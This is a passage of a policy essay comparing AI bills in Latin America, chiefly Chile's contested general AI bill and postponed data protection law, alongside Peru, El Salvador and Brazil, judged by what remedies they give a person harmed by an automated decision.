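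## AI bills in Latin America as a test of the two views

Latin American legislators are working on AI rules while this argument continues. Gutiérrez and Hurtado report that by 3 July 2026 a University of the Andes database held 716 binding rules and proposals on AI from 23 countries and territories. More than 80% of them began in 2023 or later. There were 216 in 2024, compared with no more than 38 in any year before 2023. Brazil has the most (212), followed by Mexico (126), Colombia (101), Argentina (95) and Peru (73).

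The total makes the region look more regulated than it is. Only 113 of the 716 had been approved, and only 109 of the 716 are general AI laws or bills. Another 91 authorise the use of AI in fields such as health, justice and education, so they may expose more people to automated decisions without protecting them. The database has only 26 new entries for the first half of 2026, after 206 in all of 2025, although Gutiérrez speaks of a "tsunami" that has not let up.

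### Chile's bill, 2023 to 2026

Chile's general AI bill began in 2023 as a proposal by members of the Chamber of Deputies. Danielle Zaror of the University of Chile, who spoke at the webinar that Gutiérrez and Hurtado summarise, thinks the proposal had serious technical flaws. It was still advancing, so in 2024 President Gabriel Boric's government introduced its own bill to steer the debate. Congress merged the two, and the Chamber sent the combined bill to the Senate in October 2025.

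The merged text follows the EU's AI Act and sorts systems into four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) lists social scoring, harmful manipulation of people's behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric recognition in public places among the banned uses. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order carry heavier duties. A public authority would audit high-risk systems and could impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM (about US$1.4 million in December 2026). The UTM is a Chilean tax unit that rises with inflation.

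José Antonio Kast became president in March 2026, and his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, decided to replace Boric's bill with a substitute amendment. She called the bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and objected to its European emphasis on risks and prohibitions, as T13 reported in *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The government looked instead to the United States and Singapore. Neither has a general AI law like the EU's, and Singapore has relied mostly on voluntary frameworks alongside its ordinary laws.

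Lincolao wanted a flexible law without risk categories, one that would let Chileans develop and test AI at every level. She said in Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) that a country that only observes is a passenger. She told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that fear paralyses people and that the choice between innovation and safety is false. She accepts that AI will increase unemployment but is counting on training to deal with it. Someone who shares Lara's view could also call the choice between innovation and safety false, since Lara doesn't think a right of appeal stops anyone from innovating. They would disagree with Lincolao about which protections to write into the law.

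Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) described experts' warnings that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that Lincolao's own colleagues in the finance ministry, in the ministry that handles relations with Congress and among the president's advisers raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft. One proposal would have let technology firms deduct the full cost of their equipment from taxable profits at once, instead of over several years, and officials worried about the lost revenue.

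The Senate's committee on science and the future was still waiting for the amendment in early November 2026, so it unanimously approved the existing text "in general". In Chile, such a vote means only that the members want to legislate on the subject. They vote on the individual articles later, so senators from left and right could agree on a bill that, according to Zaror in July, had little support from any side. The committee set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments.

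The government filed its text that day. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe it as a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation. It concentrates on the state's use of AI and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Congress is to settle tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works during its debate.

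### What each text offers a rejected applicant

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to screen job applications, and the software rejects a woman because she spent four years at home with her children. Under the merged text, the chain would have heavier duties because the system is used in employment. The supervisor could audit the software and fine the chain for breaking the rules, but the fine would go to the state. To get compensation, the woman would have to sue under the general rules of the Civil Code, which normally means proving that the chain was at fault.

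Zaror criticises this part of the text because it overlaps with special rules that Chile already has, such as those on state liability, and ignores the debate about strict liability for AI, under which an injured person would not need to prove fault. The text therefore places heavy demands on companies but does less for the people they harm. She also objects to its definition of an AI system, taken from the OECD, which technical experts consider too broad and imprecise.

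Under the government's amendment, the applicant would depend on other laws for any penalty and for compensation. Chile's 2012 anti-discrimination law lets people sue private parties, but she would first have to find out that software had rejected her, and why. The amendment's focus on the state would matter more to her if she had applied to a town hall.

The promise of no prior authorisation is a small change, because Boric's government presented its bill expecting companies to classify their own systems, not to wait for a licence. Removing the risk categories and the bill's own fines would change much more. For example, the ban on social scoring depends on the "unacceptable" category, so a text without categories would need to prohibit the practice another way.

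The amendment is quite close to what Amunátegui and colleagues recommended, although they did not want a general AI law at all.

### How Chile's existing rules have worked

If penalties are to come from existing laws, it matters how well Chile applies those laws to AI now. Zaror says labour inspectors have had the power since 2022 to examine the algorithms of delivery and ride platforms after a complaint, but by July 2026 she had not heard of any such inspection. The power is binding law, but drivers whose apps cut their work have so far gained little from it.

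A 2022 circular from the national consumer service had less legal force but seems to have done better. It covered chatbots, prices that change with demand, and "dark patterns", which are designs that trick customers into choices they did not intend. Retailers resisted at first, but Zaror observed broad compliance. Such circulars bind only the service's own staff, but the service can take a company to court under consumer law, so retailers risked more than their reputation. The circular's success is therefore only weak evidence for voluntary principles, though it does show that a regulator with existing powers can act without a new AI law.

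Chile's Transparency Council, the public body that oversees access to information, surveyed the algorithms the state uses. Some agencies reported simple automation as AI. More seriously, the survey found that algorithms assigned social benefits without people's knowledge, and that people had no way to claim them. According to Zaror, this led to new procedures for explanation and appeal. The Council also issued recommendations on algorithmic transparency in 2024. An official inquiry and soft law helped people get something close to due process, which is more than Canales expected of ethics in 2020. It is unclear how many people have used the procedures.

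El Mostrador's opinion column *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026) points out that Chile still has no common rules that require anyone to assess and audit high-risk systems, or to tell people when such a system influences a public decision. A family with a risk score like those of Alerta Niñez needs this information before it can appeal.

Narrower bills have been easier to pass. In July 2026 the Chamber approved in principle a separate bill on deepfakes, by 128 votes. It recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators (Cooperativa, *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA*, 2026). Zaror prefers another bill, which updates the crime of identity theft to cover AI imitations of a person's voice or image, because it closes one specific gap. Gutiérrez and Hurtado conclude that targeted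 reforms advance more easily than general laws. That is true of the cases they discuss, but a bill against deepfakes may pass easily because it places no requirements on ministries or employers that use automated decisions.

### Lara and Derechos Digitales on the bills

Lara is not known to have commented publicly on the deputies' bill of 2023, Boric's text, the Senate committee's vote or the substitute amendment. His 2023 chapter came out before the debate on Chile's bill had properly begun. He and Venturini gave their interview to APC while the bill was in the Chamber, but they spoke about large technology companies in general. In October 2026, when the government was preparing its amendment, he spoke to legislators about police and security uses of AI.

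That talk suggests he is interested in what laws allow the police to do, as well as in whether a country has an AI law. But his 2023 chapter already warned about repressive states, so the talk is weak evidence that his emphasis has moved from the need for law to its content. Derechos Digitales's clearest recorded involvement in Chilean AI legislation is its staff's part in the Chamber's 2025 proceedings on deepfakes. The organisation's criticism of government systems is relevant to the general bill, but it isn't a position on either text.

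Judging by his general argument, Lara would probably welcome strict rules for the state and object to a framework law with no penalties of its own. He would also have reason to worry about the exceptions for biometric recognition in the merged text, because they could give the police a legal basis they now lack.

### Peru, El Salvador and Brazil

Peru passed the region's first law specifically on AI, Law 31814, in July 2023. It is short, promotes the use of AI and sets out principles but no concrete duties. The government added duties in a regulation of September 2025, which bans some uses and restricts high-risk ones. Public bodies must assess the impact of their high-risk systems, but for companies the assessment is voluntary. The main AI authority cannot inspect or fine companies. Other bodies, such as the consumer and competition agency and the data protection authority, have those powers.

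Gianfranco Mejía of the Peruvian University of Applied Sciences said at the same webinar that companies will probably challenge the regulation when its duties start to apply to them. They can argue that a law written to promote AI does not authorise the government to restrict it. This is a problem for the idea that a country can start with light rules and tighten them later, because if the first law is too vague, officials may need to go back to Congress before enforcing anything stricter. The regulation also phases in its duties between September 2026 and September 2030, so for now a Peruvian rejected by a company's software has to rely mainly on consumer and data protection law.

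El Salvador passed a law in 2025 to promote AI. The law set up a national AI agency and aims to attract developers and investment. Someone who wants to contest an automated decision there would find more help in the country's 2024 data protection law.

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, offers people much more. It combines risk-based and rights-based regulation. Everyone would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. If a high-risk system made a decision about someone, that person could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. People could enforce these rights in court, alone or as a group, and companies would face fines of up to 50 million reais (or 2% of revenue) for each violation.

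Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, but it does not require a human to do the review. When automated checks turned down applicants for Emergency Aid, a second computer check against the same faulty registration database would probably have given the same answer. Under the Senate's text, an official could have looked at the applicant's documents and corrected the mistake.

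| Law or bill | What an affected person can demand | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, merged text of the AI bill | Compensation under the Civil Code | The courts; a supervisor can also fine the operator |
| Chile, substitute amendment | Mostly whatever other laws provide | Authorities and courts under sectoral and general laws |
| Peru, Law 31814 and its regulation | Little against companies | Several authorities, under their own laws |
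| El Salvador, AI promotion law | Little; data protection law is more useful | Depends on the other law |
| Brazil, Senate text of Bill 2338/2023 | An explanation, a challenge and human review | Regulators and the courts |

Lara's approach favours Brazil's text, because a person who is harmed can start a case without waiting for a regulator. Brazil's text is also the most complicated of these texts, and companies would have to explain many decisions that nobody contests.

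### Chile's postponed data protection law

The clearest answer for the rejected applicant in Chile comes from Law 21.719, a data protection reform published in December 2024. It gives people the right to object to decisions based on automated processing of their personal data, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects or significantly affect them. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the person has expressly agreed, or a law allows it with safeguards. Even then, the organisation must explain the decision, let the person give her side, and provide human intervention and a review.

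The supermarket chain would therefore have to tell the applicant why the software rejected her and have a person review her application. If it refused, she could complain to a new Personal Data Protection Agency and challenge the agency's ruling in court. She would not need to show that the system belongs to a risk category. The Alerta Niñez case is less certain, because the agency or a court would have to decide whether an official's visit is "based on" automated processing. The law also covers only decisions that use personal data, so it would not replace audits of a whole system.

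The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The government asked Congress for another year so that companies and public bodies could adapt and the agency could issue rules. It also proposed enlarging the agency's council from three members to five, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The president chooses the members, but two-thirds of all senators must agree. The two-thirds requirement makes it harder for a government to fill the council with its allies, but it also lets a third of the Senate hold up appointments.

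24 Horas reported in *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) that Congress approved postponing the law to 15 October 2027 in a November vote, partly because the agency was still not in place. El Mostrador reported in *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) that the bill also provides for the early appointment of the council, and that the government expects the agency to explain, before the new date, how it will apply the law.

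Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals, mostly blames the state for the delay. He said in Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026) that the agency should have existed since May and that the government should have quickly nominated new council members. He would have accepted a delay of six months at most. He also thinks the delay rewards companies that did nothing in the two years they had to prepare, while those that spent money on compliance must keep paying for it. His members earn their living from compliance work, but the point is sound, because fewer companies will prepare for the next deadline if they learn that deadlines move.

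Former senator Felipe Harboe suggested to the Senate committee that the law could apply in stages, with its substantive rules staying in force. This would have helped the rejected applicant more than a full postponement, because she could have demanded an explanation while the agency was still hiring staff. She would have had a claim, though without an agency she might have had to bring it in court, which is slow and expensive.

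The delay also affects Chile's AI bill. If Congress had passed Boric's text in 2025, supervising AI would have fallen to an agency that did not yet exist. This supports the argument about weak regulators, although the government contributed to the weakness by setting up the agency slowly.

The EU has had a similar problem despite having far more money and staff. Gutiérrez and Hurtado note that late technical standards were one reason it postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026 in areas such as employment and education. A company may have to make a system accurate, for example, but without a standard, the company and the regulator can struggle to know how accurate is enough.

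Until such duties apply, a person can't enforce them any more than she can enforce an ethics code. They still differ somewhat from a code, because a legal deadline gives companies a reason to start preparing, and a government has to get legislation passed to move that deadline. The EU also did not postpone its bans on practices such as social scoring, which have applied since February 2025.
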